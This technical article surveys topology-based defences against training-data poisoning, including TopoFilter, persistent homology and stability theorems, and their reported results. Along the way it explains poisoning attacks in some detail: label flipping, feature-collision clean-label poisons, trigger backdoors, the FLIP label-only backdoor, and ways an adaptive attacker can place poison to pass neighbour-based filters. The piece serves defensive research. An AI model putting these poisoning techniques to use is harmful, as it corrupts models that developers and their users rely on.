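# Topology-based defences against data poisoning in machine learning

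## Data poisoning and the topological tools used against it

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. Topology-based defences look for the damage in the shape of the data, meaning which points form a connected group, which points are neighbours, and whether the points surround a hole. Some of these defences find poisoned examples so that the developer can remove them. The rest leave the training data unchanged and examine something else, such as a finished model or the inputs it receives in use.

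Data poisoning works because developers gather training data from places they do not control. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who plant corrupted files on the web for harvesting bots to collect, and others who send bad examples straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. Federated learning is also vulnerable. Many devices ("clients") train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, so a malicious participant controls both the data on the device and the update it sends.

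### Label flips, clean-label attacks and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) classifies poisoning attacks by their goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers overall accuracy, targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning causes errors on any input that carries a particular pattern. Attacks also differ in what they change, which may be only labels, only inputs, or both.

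Label flipping changes only the labels in the training set, for example by marking a photograph of a cat as "dog". Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can do far less damage than the worst possible set of flips. Finding that set is computationally intractable, so attackers use heuristics. Label noise, by contrast, means wrong labels that arise by accident, and researchers usually model it as random flips. Good results on label noise therefore don't show that a filter works against flips chosen by an attacker.

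Clean-label targeted poisoning leaves the labels correct and alters the inputs slightly. Suppose the attacker wants one specific photograph of a fish, t, to come out as "dog". In the feature-collision method that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker starts from an ordinary dog photograph b and searches for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the representation of x, the vector of activations that x produces at a given layer of a network. The term with f moves the new image's representation towards that of the fish. The term with β keeps the image looking like the original dog, so a human checker sees a dog labelled "dog" and accepts it. A model trained on enough such images learns that the region around the fish's representation belongs to the class "dog". The attacker does not alter the fish photograph. The method works well when the victim builds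 on a public pre-trained network that the attacker can also download, but it is unreliable when the attacker has to guess the victim's architecture.

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and that appears only when the input carries a trigger. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with handwritten digits. The attacker takes some images of the digit 9, puts a small white mark (the trigger) in the upper-left corner, labels them 0 (the target class), and adds them to the clean training images. Each altered image x becomes (1 − m)x + mδ, where the mask m selects the corner and δ is the mark. The trained model reads an ordinary 9 as a 9 and a marked 9 as a 0, whereas a model trained only on clean data ignores the mark. Accuracy on an ordinary test set does not reveal the backdoor,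 because no test image carries the mark. Goldblum and colleagues recount a 2017 example in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

Backdoor attacks can also be clean-label. An attacker can take images from the target class, distort them slightly so that they are hard for the network to learn, and then add the trigger. The labels are still correct, but the trigger is now the easiest feature for the network to learn.

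A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and about what the defender can do. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, which is often unrealistic but gives the worst case. The designer of an adaptive attack also knows the defence it has to pass. The attacker's capabilities include the share of the data they can tamper with (Cinà and colleagues count up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium) and whether they can change labels or even run the training. The assumptions about the defender cover whether they can see the training data, hold a separate set of clean data, control the training procedure and read the model's parameters. Many disagreements about whether a defence works come from differences in these assumptions.

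### Five things a defence can inspect

The word "defence" covers quite different services. The table sorts them by the object they inspect.

| What the defence inspects | What the defender can do after an alarm | What the defence leaves unrepaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single training examples | Delete or relabel the flagged examples and train again | Poisoned examples that the filter missed |
| A whole dataset | Refuse the dataset or set it aside | The dataset itself, since the alarm does not point to particular examples |
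| Updates from federated clients | Drop or down-weight the suspect client | The client's own data, which the server never sees |
| A trained model | Discard the model or pass it to a repair method | The training data, which can poison the next model too |
| Inputs to a deployed model | Refuse to act on the suspect input | The backdoor, which stays in the model |

Only inspecting individual examples can remove the poison from a training set. Even after filtering, a model already trained on the poison keeps what it learned until someone retrains it. PatchSearch, a filter for image models that appears in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), requires two training runs. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, searches for poisoned samples and removes them, then trains a final model on the remaining data.

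Researchers disagree about how reliable such filters are. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rates most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors, though it bases this rating on work from 2021 and 2022. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adds newer evidence for this view. It describes a poisoning attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample, and reports that even a defender who knows exactly how the data was poisoned cannot filter the poison out. One attack doesn't prove that every filter fails, but it does show that a dataset can pass inspection and still be poisoned. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

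Inspecting a whole dataset is coarser than inspecting individual examples. It usually means measuring how far the dataset is from a trusted one, so the defender needs a trusted dataset. A result that suggests poisoning may be enough reason to reject a supplier's data, but if the data are irreplaceable, the defender still has to find the bad examples another way.

In federated learning, the server has little choice but to inspect updates. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a malicious client controls its examples, labels and update, but holds only a small share of the total data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects privacy by masking each update before it leaves the client, prevents the server from screening individual updates for poison with topological or any other methods.

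Model inspection suits someone who downloads a trained network. Zheng and colleagues assume the user has the model and a few clean samples but no poisoned ones, and their detector uses the shape of the correlations between neurons. If it flags the model, the user has a reason not to deploy it. The detector cannot identify the poisoned training examples, which the user may never have had.

Filtering inputs at run time helps only when the attack leaves a detectable trace in the input, such as a trigger added to an image. It does not help in the clean-label example, where the fish photograph is unaltered, or against label flipping, which shifts the model's decision boundary so that it misclassifies ordinary inputs.

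Researchers score detectors with the same few measures, whatever the detectors inspect. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. For example, if 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 450 poisoned images and misses 50. It also discards 2,475 clean images, so only about 15% of the images it discards are poisoned. Whether the remaining 50 poisoned images still create the backdoor depends on the attack and can't be determined from these rates alone.

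Both rates depend on where the defender sets the alarm threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a filter in use has to run at some threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still miss many poisoned items at the low false positive rates that a large dataset requires. The items scored are whole models in some evaluations and training examples in others. These are different tasks, so comparing an AUC from one with an AUC from the other does not show which defence is better.

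### Neighbour graphs and neighbour ranks

All the topological defences start with a set of points and a measure of the distance between them. The points may be images, representations, client updates or neurons. A plain outlier filter can use the same information to compute each point's average distance to its k nearest neighbours and flag the points with high averages, on the assumption that poison sits in sparse regions. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (Chazal and Michel, 2017) presents a closely related quantity, the distance-to-a-measure, as a way to keep outliers from distorting a topological analysis.

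Poisoned points are not always sparse, so a density filter can miss them. In the digits example, the class "0" might hold 950 genuine zeros and 50 marked nines. Because the nines share a trigger, the network might map them to a tight clump some distance from the zeros. Each nine would then be close to many other nines, and the filter would pass it. The same filter might well flag some genuine zeros that are oddly written.

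A k-nearest-neighbour graph, which joins each point to the k points closest to it, deals with this case. A connected component is a set of points that can all reach one another along edges. With k = 5, each nine links to five other nines. If no zero has a nine among its five nearest points, no edge crosses the gap, and the clump is a separate component however dense it is. TopoFilter, which filters training examples by connected components, relies on this kind of separation.

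Any path between two groups of points makes them one component, so a single point in the gap can merge a clump with the main body while the average distances hardly change. Small groups also cannot form separate components. At k = 5, each point links to five neighbours, so every point in a clump of five or fewer must have at least one link outside it. A low k therefore tends to break clean data into fragments, while a high k ties small batches of poison to the clean examples. The method also assumes what the literature calls latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the model's representations. An attacker who breaks this assumption defeats the graph at any value of k.

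Multiplying every distance by ten leaves a k-nearest-neighbour graph unchanged, because each point keeps the same neighbours, whereas a graph that joins all points within a fixed radius would break into disconnected pieces. Ranking the reference examples by their distance from an input also removes the effect of scale, since it keeps only their order. Distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in one layer of a network and 20, 50 and 90 in another both give the ranks 1, 2 and 3. The raw distances would not be comparable, since layers differ in width and in the typical size of their activations. TED, which tracks an input's nearest neighbours through the layers, needs ranks that can be compared between them.

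Ranks also discard information about distance. Even an input that resembles nothing in the reference set has a nearest neighbour, and that neighbour has rank 1 whether it lies at distance 0.01 or 100. A density measure would detect the difference. Ranks are also only loosely "topological", since smoothly stretching the space can reorder the neighbours without changing its topology in the strict sense.

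### Persistent homology and the unit square

Building a graph of neighbouring points requires choosing either a number of neighbours, k, or a radius. Persistent homology avoids this choice by going through all radii in turn and recording the scales at which components and holes appear and disappear. It describes the set of points as a whole and does not score individual points.

Most of these defences use the Vietoris–Rips filtration, which *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) defines using a distance scale r. At each scale, every group of points whose pairwise distances are all at most r adds a piece to a shape. Two points give an edge, three a filled triangle, four a solid tetrahedron, and so on. As r rises, the shape gains pieces and never loses any, and the filtration is the resulting family of shapes.

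A feature's birth is the scale at which it appears, and its death is the scale at which it disappears. At r = 0 every point is a separate component, so all components have birth 0. A component dies when an edge merges it with another. A loop is born when edges close a ring around an empty area, and it dies when triangles fill that area. Higher-dimensional holes, such as the cavity inside a sphere, follow the same pattern. The persistence diagram plots each feature as one point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. Long-lived features lie far above the diagonal line where birth equals death, while short-lived ones, which analysts usually treat as noise, lie near it.

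The four corners of a square with side 1 are the smallest example with a loop. Of the six pairwise distances, the four sides are 1 and the two diagonals are √2, about 1.414.

- From r = 0 until just below 1 there are no edges, so there are four components.
- At r = 1 all four sides appear together. Three of them would be enough to join the corners into one piece, so three components die at 1 and one lives on for ever. The fourth side closes the ring, and a loop is born at 1. There are no triangles yet, because any three corners include a pair at distance 1.414.
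- At r ≈ 1.414 both diagonals appear. Every group of three corners now qualifies as a triangle, the triangles fill the square, and the loop dies.

The diagram for components therefore has three points at (0, 1) and one at (0, ∞), and the diagram for loops has one point at (1, 1.414). The loop's persistence, death minus birth, is 0.414. Bukkuri, Andor and Darcy (2021) run the same process on five points from a circle in *Applications of Topological Data Analysis in Oncology*. They note that the average of data on a circle is the centre, where there are no data, so a plain distance summary misses the circular shape.

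Scale here always means the pairwise distance itself. *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis* (2026) instead joins two points when their distance is at most 2ε and uses ε as the scale, which halves every birth and death value. Under that convention, the loop in the square runs from 0.5 to 0.707.

To compare two datasets one compares their diagrams, and the usual yardstick is the bottleneck distance. Pair each point of one diagram with a point of the other, or with the diagonal if it has no good partner. The cost of a pair is the difference in births or the difference in deaths, whichever is larger. The cost of the whole matching is the cost of its worst pair, and the bottleneck distance is the lowest cost that any matching can achieve:

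d_b(D, D′) = min over matchings of max over matched pairs of max(|birth − birth′|, |death − death′|)

A square of side 1.1 has a loop that is born at 1.1 and dies at about 1.556. Compared with the unit square's loop, it is born 0.1 later and dies about 0.14 later. Matching the two loops gives a distance of about 0.14, the larger of the two differences. Matching both to the diagonal would give about 0.23, half the persistence of the larger loop. The bottleneck distance between the loop diagrams is the smaller of these two distances, about 0.14.

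The bottleneck distance counts only the matched pair of points that are farthest apart, so a hundred small shifts register no more strongly than the largest one. Chazal and Michel name this as a drawback and mention a variant, the Wasserstein distance, that sums over all pairs. The choice matters for poisoning because an attack may create one large new feature or make many slight changes.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

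The stability theorem is the main mathematical argument for trusting these diagrams. In words: if a dataset changes only slightly, its persistence diagram changes only slightly as well. In the form that Chazal and colleagues prove, for two point sets X and Y and with scale equal to pairwise distance,

d_b(Dgm(X), Dgm(Y)) ≤ 2 · d_GH(X, Y)

Here d_GH is the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. It is defined using pairings of the two sets that give every point at least one partner in the other set. The distortion of a pairing is the largest difference between the distance separating two points in one set and the distance separating their partners in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion that any pairing achieves, so the right-hand side of the inequality equals that smallest distortion.

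To see why the theorem holds, suppose no pairwise distance differs by more than e between X and Y. Any edge or triangle present in X at scale r is then present in Y by scale r + e, and vice versa. A standard algebraic result turns this relation between the two filtrations into a matching of their diagrams in which no birth or death moves by more than e. The squares reach this bound. Pairing each corner with its counterpart changes the sides by 0.1 and the diagonals by 0.14, so e is 0.14, which is exactly the distance between the loop diagrams.

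The factor of 2 depends on how scale is defined. *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022) states the bound for the Rips filtration without it, which is the form the theorem takes when scale is half the pairwise distance. A threshold copied from one paper into another can therefore be off by a factor of two. The proof never uses the triangle inequality, so the theorem also covers measures that are not true distances, such as one minus the correlation between two neurons, which Zheng and colleagues use.

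If noise moves every point by at most δ, no pairwise distance changes by more than 2δ, and so no birth or death does either. A defender can therefore rule out small jitter as the cause of a large change in the diagram. However, the theorem gives no lower bound on the change, and an attacker who keeps the altered points close to the originals, in whatever space the defender inspects, is guaranteed that the diagram will hardly move. The choice of space matters because points that are close in pixels may be far apart in representation, a gap that the feature-collision attack exploits. The theorem also does not imply that clean and poisoned data have different diagrams to begin with, so each defence has to show this empirically.

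The guarantee is also much weaker when someone adds points than when someone moves them. For example, a fifth point at the centre of the unit square is 0.707 from each corner, so it connects to all four corners at scale 0.707. When the sides appear at scale 1, each immediately completes a triangle with the centre, so the loop that was the dataset's only hole never forms. This is consistent with the theorem, because the new point is not close to any corner and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is correspondingly large, but it means the theorem guarantees little in this case. Chazal and Michel warn that distance-based topological methods can fail completely when there are outliers, and an attacker who adds training examples can choose where the outliers go.

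Label flipping changes no inputs, so the persistence diagram of the inputs stays the same however many labels the attacker switches. Topological methods can detect the attack only if the defender also uses the labels, either by splitting the points into classes before analysing their shape or by taking the points from the representations of a model trained on those labels.

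## Filtering training examples by connected components

TopoFilter removes suspect examples from a training set by building a k-nearest-neighbour graph and keeping only the core of each class's largest connected component. Wu, Zheng and colleagues introduced it in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (2020) to handle accidentally wrong labels. They mention data poisoning as another source of wrong labels, but their experiments include no attacker and so don't show whether the filter works against deliberate poisoning.

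A network trained only on correct labels represents cats in one cluster and dogs in another. If an annotator then labels a few random cats "dog", those cats still lie in the cat cluster, so they are stray points far from the main group of examples labelled "dog". In practice, nobody has such a network, and one trained on the wrong labels places some of the mislabelled cats among the dogs, which makes them harder to separate. TopoFilter therefore alternates between filtering the data and improving the network.

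### How TopoFilter selects examples

The steps below include the settings for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images.

1. Train the network on all the data, wrong labels included, for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training set). The sample command in the code that Wu and colleagues released starts filtering at epoch 30.
2. Run every training example through the network, record its representation at the penultimate layer (512 numbers), and build a k-nearest-neighbour graph with k = 4. Two examples share an edge if either is among the other's four nearest.
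3. For each class, delete all examples that carry other labels, along with their edges. Keep the largest connected component of what remains.
4. Pool the components of all classes. For each pooled example, find its 32 nearest neighbours in the pool, and keep the example only if at least a fraction ζ (zeta) of them carry the same label. The experiments use ζ = 0.5.
5. Train on the examples that survive, and return to step 2 every five epochs.

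Step 1 relies on networks learning the features that most examples of a class share early in training, before they memorise individual wrong labels. In step 3, a cat labelled "dog" among correctly labelled cats loses all its edges because every neighbour has a different label. Step 4, the ζ-filter, removes the outer layer of each component, where wrong labels are most common. Step 2 always uses the full training set, so an example discarded in one round can return in a later one.

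The choice of k affects how many clean examples the component rule discards. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) gives thresholds for n points scattered at random in a square. The graph is almost surely disconnected if k is below 0.304 log n and almost surely connected if k is above 0.514 log n. Wu and colleagues set aside a fifth of CIFAR-10 for validation, which leaves 40,000 images. The thresholds are then about 3.2 and 5.4, so k = 4 falls between them. Representations in 512 dimensions don't behave exactly like points in a square, but TopoFilter discards any fragments that a low k produces, whether their labels are right or wrong. The released code comes with advice to raise k when 80% or more of the labels are wrong. That makes sense, because step 3 then deletes most of each correct example's neighbours.

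Finding the neighbours and components takes less than a second per round on CIFAR-10 and about 25 seconds on a dataset of 260,000 images. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) criticises selection methods that evaluate the whole training set before every epoch, because this slows training on large datasets. TopoFilter evaluates the whole set every fifth epoch on CIFAR-10, but every epoch in its largest experiment.

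### The purity and abundancy theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two results for a problem with two classes, 0 and 1. Write τ₀₁ for the probability that a true 0 receives the label 1, and τ₁₀ for the reverse. Let η₁(x) be the probability that an example with representation x truly belongs to class 1. The probability that it carries the label 1 is then

η̃₁(x) = (1 − τ₀₁ − τ₁₀) · η₁(x) + τ₀₁

and the formula for class 0 has τ₁₀ as its last term. The theorems need these assumptions:

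- The representations lie in a bounded region (in technical terms, their density has compact support).
- The class probabilities vary continuously with x.
- Each class has a single connected region in which it is the most likely class under both the true and the observed labels.
- Both flip rates are below one half, and whether a label flips does not depend on x.

The threshold must also satisfy ζ > (1 + |τ₁₀ − τ₀₁|)/2. If 20% of ones are flipped to zeros and 10% of zeros to ones, ζ must exceed 0.55. Around a point on the true boundary between the classes, where η₁ = 0.5, about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 55% of the labels are then 0, although both classes are equally likely. A threshold of 0.55 or less could therefore keep examples labelled 0 that are more likely to be ones.

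Purity is the probability that an example's label is correct, given the label and the representation. The purity theorem compares the lowest purity among the kept examples with the lowest purity in the raw data. With enough data and a suitable k, the filter raises this minimum, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, by at least

(ζ′ − max(τ₀₁, τ₁₀)) · min(τ₀₀, τ₁₁) / (ζ′ · (1 − τ₀₁ − τ₁₀))

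where τ₀₀ and τ₁₁ are the probabilities that a label stays correct and ζ′ lies halfway between ζ and its lower limit. For flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 and ζ = 0.75, ζ′ is 0.65 and the expression comes to about 0.79. The minimum in the raw data is zero whenever some inputs certainly belong to one class, since any such input with the other label is wrong. So every kept example is at least 79% likely to have the right label. The theorem also guarantees some gain in average purity.

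The abundancy theorem guarantees that, as the dataset grows, the filter keeps a share of examples at least as large as the share lying where one class has probability ζ or more. Raising ζ therefore gives purer data but less of it.

The proof first shows that all the examples in a class's confident region join into one component if k is large enough. It then shows that no edge runs from that region to the doubtful area near the boundary, provided k is not too large. Finally, it shows that any remaining doubtful examples fail the ζ-filter because too few of their neighbours share their label. The proof adapts earlier work on clustering without labels. *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (2009) proves that the graph's components can match the true clusters once low-density background points are removed.

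These theorems explain why the method's design is sensible, but they don't guarantee the results of the reported experiments. They cover one round of filtering, not the repeated cycle. They require ζ above 0.5 even when the flip rates are equal, while the experiments use exactly 0.5 (Wu and colleagues note that the limit can be lower with more than two classes). They also require k to grow faster than log n, which is about 10.6 for 40,000 examples, while the experiments use a k of 4. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (2020), one reviewer complained that the size of the gain was not tied to the confidence level, so the guaranteed gain in average purity could be tiny. The meta-review praised the theoretical backing but asked for a better discussion of the purity theorem.

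### Results on random label noise

In 2020, Wu and colleagues tested uniform and pair flipping of labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Uniform flipping changes a label to any other class with equal probability. Pair flipping changes all the flipped labels of a class to one particular other class, as when annotators confuse two similar animals. The researchers used a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which reaches 92.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.4% on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. They compared ordinary training and twelve other methods, running each five times. The simpler variant TopoCC omits the ζ-filter and keeps the whole largest component.

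| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Best rival method | TopoCC | TopoFilter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.8 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 42.0 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair | 84.9 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 50.4 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 38.7 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair | 42.3 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

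The best competing method in these rows is either PENCIL, which corrects labels during training, or RoG, which fits a generative classifier to the network's features. TopoFilter had the highest average in all 14 settings that Wu and colleagues tried, but it led the best competitor by only 0.3 to 1.7 points. They report that the improvement is statistically significant in every setting. The printed averages and standard deviations don't support this everywhere. For CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise, TopoFilter averaged 45.7 and PENCIL 45.3. Given the printed deviations over five runs, the t-statistic for that gap is about 0.5, and significance requires about 2.3. A NeurIPS reviewer had also objected to the overlapping deviations. TopoFilter seems to have matched or slightly beaten the best methods of 2020.

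All the methods also used a clean validation set to choose the final model. TopoFilter performed almost as well when that set was small or noisy, which matters for a defender who has no trusted data.

The TopoCC column separates the contributions of the two rules, which vary widely. On CIFAR-10 with 40% pair flipping, the component rule adds 0.5 points to ordinary training and the ζ-filter adds another 2.5. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, they add 16 and 4.1 points respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that the largest component still contains enough wrong labels to hurt the model.

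TopoFilter was also tested on naturally occurring label noise, using Clothing1M. This dataset has a million clothing images from shopping websites, in 14 classes, and only about 62% of them are labelled correctly. With training on a roughly balanced subset of 260,000 images, TopoFilter reached 74.10% test accuracy, against 73.49% for PENCIL and 68.94% for ordinary training. It also had the highest average accuracy on ModelNet40, a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, so the results aren't confined to photographs.

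Later independent tests are less favourable. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, compared TopoFilter with two other filters, Area under the Margin and Confident Learning, on satellite and aerial images. They injected label noise at rates from 10% to 70%. Area under the Margin tracks a network's confidence in the given label over other labels during training, and Confident Learning uses predicted probabilities to estimate which classes annotators confuse. All three filters usually lowered the share of wrong labels, but not when heavy noise was concentrated in a few class confusions.

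TopoFilter came last in the hardest setting, with 70% concentrated noise. Its F1 score was at least 0.5, which Kröber and colleagues call decent. F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the filter flags. When 70% of labels are wrong, flagging a random 70% of the examples gives an F1 of 0.7, so a score near 0.5 would be worse than guessing.

An experiment in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) suggests that filtering too early achieves little. It followed 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compared the persistent homology of correctly and wrongly labelled examples, in samples of 300. At epoch 10 there was no detectable difference. By epoch 50 the wrongly labelled samples had 1.29 to 1.37 times the persistence of the clean ones, although the network still predicted the original label for 71–79% of the wrongly labelled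 images. There seems to be a period in which the two groups already differ in shape but the network has not yet memorised most of the wrong labels, which suits TopoFilter's design. However, the epoch numbers won't carry over to other training setups, and a difference between whole groups doesn't show that a filter can sort individual examples.

### Whether the method is topological

One NeurIPS reviewer questioned the method's name, arguing that it is more geometric than topological because it depends on distances in Euclidean space, whereas a topological method would normally use persistence diagrams and holes. The authors replied that they had first tried a loss function based on persistent homology, but the noisy classifier was a poor basis for it, and the method evolved from that attempt. They agreed that geometry matters but pointed out that their guarantees rest on connectivity, which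 is a topological property. The reviewer accepted this.

The answer is fair for the component rule, since connected components are the simplest features that persistent homology records. It does not apply to the ζ-filter, which takes a vote among nearest neighbours and needs no topology. On CIFAR-10 with 40% pair flipping, most of the improvement came from this vote, so evidence that TopoFilter works only partly supports the value of topology. The distinction also matters for poisoning, because an attacker has to evade the two rules in different ways.

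### Random flips and chosen flips

The theorems assume that label flips do not depend on the input, but an attacker has good reason to violate this assumption. If an attacker relabels only 3% of the training set but chooses every image in one small region of the representation space, the average flip rate is far below one half, while the rate inside that region is 100%. Every neighbour there has the same wrong label, so the examples pass the ζ-filter at any threshold. Backdoor attacks also violate the more basic assumption that only labels change, because adding triggers to images moves them in the representation space.

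Starting from an early network may not help either. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested the BadNets attack, which uses a fixed trigger, with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. Training loss on the poisoned examples fell faster when there were more of them. A network can learn a trigger early because it is a simple pattern that many examples share, whereas random wrong labels have no pattern in common. The network may therefore already group the poisoned examples with the target class when TopoFilter begins to filter.

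*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of the neighbour vote under attack. It studies FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes training labels but not images. The attacker first trains networks on an ordinary backdoored dataset, then searches for changes to the clean images' labels that make a new network train in a similar way. Flipping 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made a network classify 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer.

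The flips are far from random, because the attacker ranks the images and flips those that help the backdoor most. When the attacker wanted dogs to become cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips fell on dogs, about 28% of all the dogs in the training set. If those flips were random and dogs and cats were the only classes, a ζ above about 0.64 would satisfy the theorem.

Dey and Islam score each example by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different label, which is one minus the share that the ζ-filter uses. They keep this test fixed and change only the representations. For the dog-to-cat attack the AUC was

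- 0.546, close to chance, on the penultimate layer of the poisoned network;
- 0.967 on DINOv2, a public image encoder whose weights they left fixed and which never receives the dataset's labels;
- 0.995 on a network with the same architecture that they trained on the clean labels.

The penultimate layer is therefore useful for finding wrong labels until the network fits the poisoned examples. After that, the dogs mislabelled as cats lie among the cats, so the vote matches their wrong labels.

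This is a serious concern for TopoFilter, but Dey and Islam didn't test TopoFilter itself. They used a network that had finished 200 epochs of training on all the poisoned labels, and they scored the vote without the component rule. TopoFilter starts filtering earlier and retrains only on the examples it keeps. If the first rounds catch most of the flipped labels, the later representations should improve. Otherwise, the network continues to train on the poisoned examples, and each round makes them harder to find.

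An obvious modification is to build the graph on features from a fixed public encoder. Dey and Islam used the neighbour test on DINOv2 features to delete about 3,000 images, then retrained the model. The share of trucks with the trigger that the model classified as deer fell from 99.7% to 8.6%. For dogs and cats, the attack's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 53.6%, despite the AUC of 0.967.

Even on a fixed encoder, an attacker who knows the threshold can look for images that pass the filter. Dey and Islam found 265 dog images with cats as at least half of their neighbours, so relabelling them "cat" would satisfy a ζ of 0.5. They found no truck images that could be relabelled "deer" in the same way. The number of images an adaptive attacker can use therefore depends on how much the two classes overlap, and a filter that works for one pair of classes may fail for another.

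### Three arrangements of poison in a small graph

A small example shows what the component rule adds to the vote. It is an analysis of the two rules, not an experimental result. It uses the handwritten digits from the backdoor attack described earlier and places each representation on a line. Six genuine zeros lie at integer positions 0 to 5, and six genuine nines at 20 to 25. The graph uses k = 2. A training example passes the label test if at least half of its three nearest neighbours among all the training examples share its label. Every poisoned example is a nine that the attacker has labelled 0.

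| Poisoned examples | Component rule | Label test | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered flips at 20.5 and 24.5 | Each is alone among the examples labelled 0 | Fail (all neighbours labelled 9) | Removed |
| Dense cluster at 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 | A component of four, apart from the six zeros | Pass (all neighbours labelled 0) | Removed |
| The same cluster and one more at 7.5 | One component with the six zeros | Pass (all neighbours labelled 0) | All five kept |

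TopoFilter was built for scattered flips, and either rule would remove them. The component rule is more useful against the dense cluster. The marked nines there have only one another as neighbours, so a vote among neighbours would keep them, but the component rule removes them because they are not connected to the larger group.

That protection depends on the genuine zeros forming the larger group. If the attacker puts seven marked nines in the cluster, the cluster becomes the largest component labelled 0, and TopoFilter keeps the poison and throws away all six genuine zeros. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training set gives the attacker 5,000 examples, as many as each class has. The attacker needs fewer if the genuine class splits into several components. The defender would probably notice, however, because the retrained model would do badly on ordinary zeros.

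In the last row of the table, a single extra example defeats the filter. The point at 7.5 has the zero at 5 and the marked nine at 10 as its two nearest neighbours, so it connects the groups. The graph has an edge between two points when either is among the other's nearest neighbours. A stricter graph would have an edge only when each is among the other's nearest neighbours. The two nearest neighbours of the zero at 5 are the points at 4 and 3, so the point at 7.5 would no longer connect the groups. However, the stricter graph would have fewer edges, and more clean examples would end up in fragments.

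A cluster of k or fewer points connects to other points without a bridge, because each point links to k others and at least one of them must be outside the cluster. With k = 4, the four marked nines would link to the zero at 5 and join the zeros' component.

Clean-label backdoors can produce the connected arrangement by themselves, because the poisoned images do belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes clean-label and feature-collision poisons as lying on or near the legitimate data, where simple label checks miss them. Whether the filter removes a feature-collision poison depends on which network supplies the representations. The altered dog photograph lies among the fish in the network the attacker used to craft it, so most of its neighbours are labelled "fish" and the filter has a good chance of removing it. After training on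 the poison, the network may place the photograph with the dogs instead.

### Later filters based on neighbour graphs

*NGC* (2021), short for Noisy Graph Cleaning, also builds a k-nearest-neighbour graph, but it corrects labels before it selects examples. It spreads label information along the edges, so an example whose neighbours are labelled "cat" shifts towards that label. It then selects examples by label confidence and position in the graph. Using either criterion alone gave worse results, which fits the finding that TopoCC does worse than TopoFilter. Correcting labels by their neighbours adds a risk under attack, because the neighbours in a dense cluster of poison would reinforce the wrong label.

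*Graph TopoFilter* (Budniak and Kajdanowicz, 2023) addresses a different weakness, the loss of clean examples near the border between similar classes. The paper uses service records for Whirlpool ovens, each containing a customer's description of a fault and labelled with the part that the technician replaced. Faults in related parts produce similar descriptions, so correctly labelled records for one part are often surrounded by records for another. TopoFilter deletes those neighbours when it builds the component, which leaves the correct records disconnected from it.

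Their solution uses a graph of related classes that someone who knows the product can draw up. When the algorithm looks for the largest component of a class, it leaves in examples of related classes so that they can link examples of that class. It then removes the related examples and keeps those of the original class. The dataset had 62,312 records in 46 classes, and experts checked the labels for six of the parts. On the full dataset, the F1 score for identifying clean records rose from 0.82 with TopoFilter to 0.89. With a random 20% of the data, it rose from 0.70 to 0.89.

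Budniak and Kajdanowicz set ζ to 0, which switches off the label vote, so their baseline is effectively TopoCC. The new method's gain also came entirely from recall. It kept many more of the clean records, but a larger share of the records it kept were not clean.

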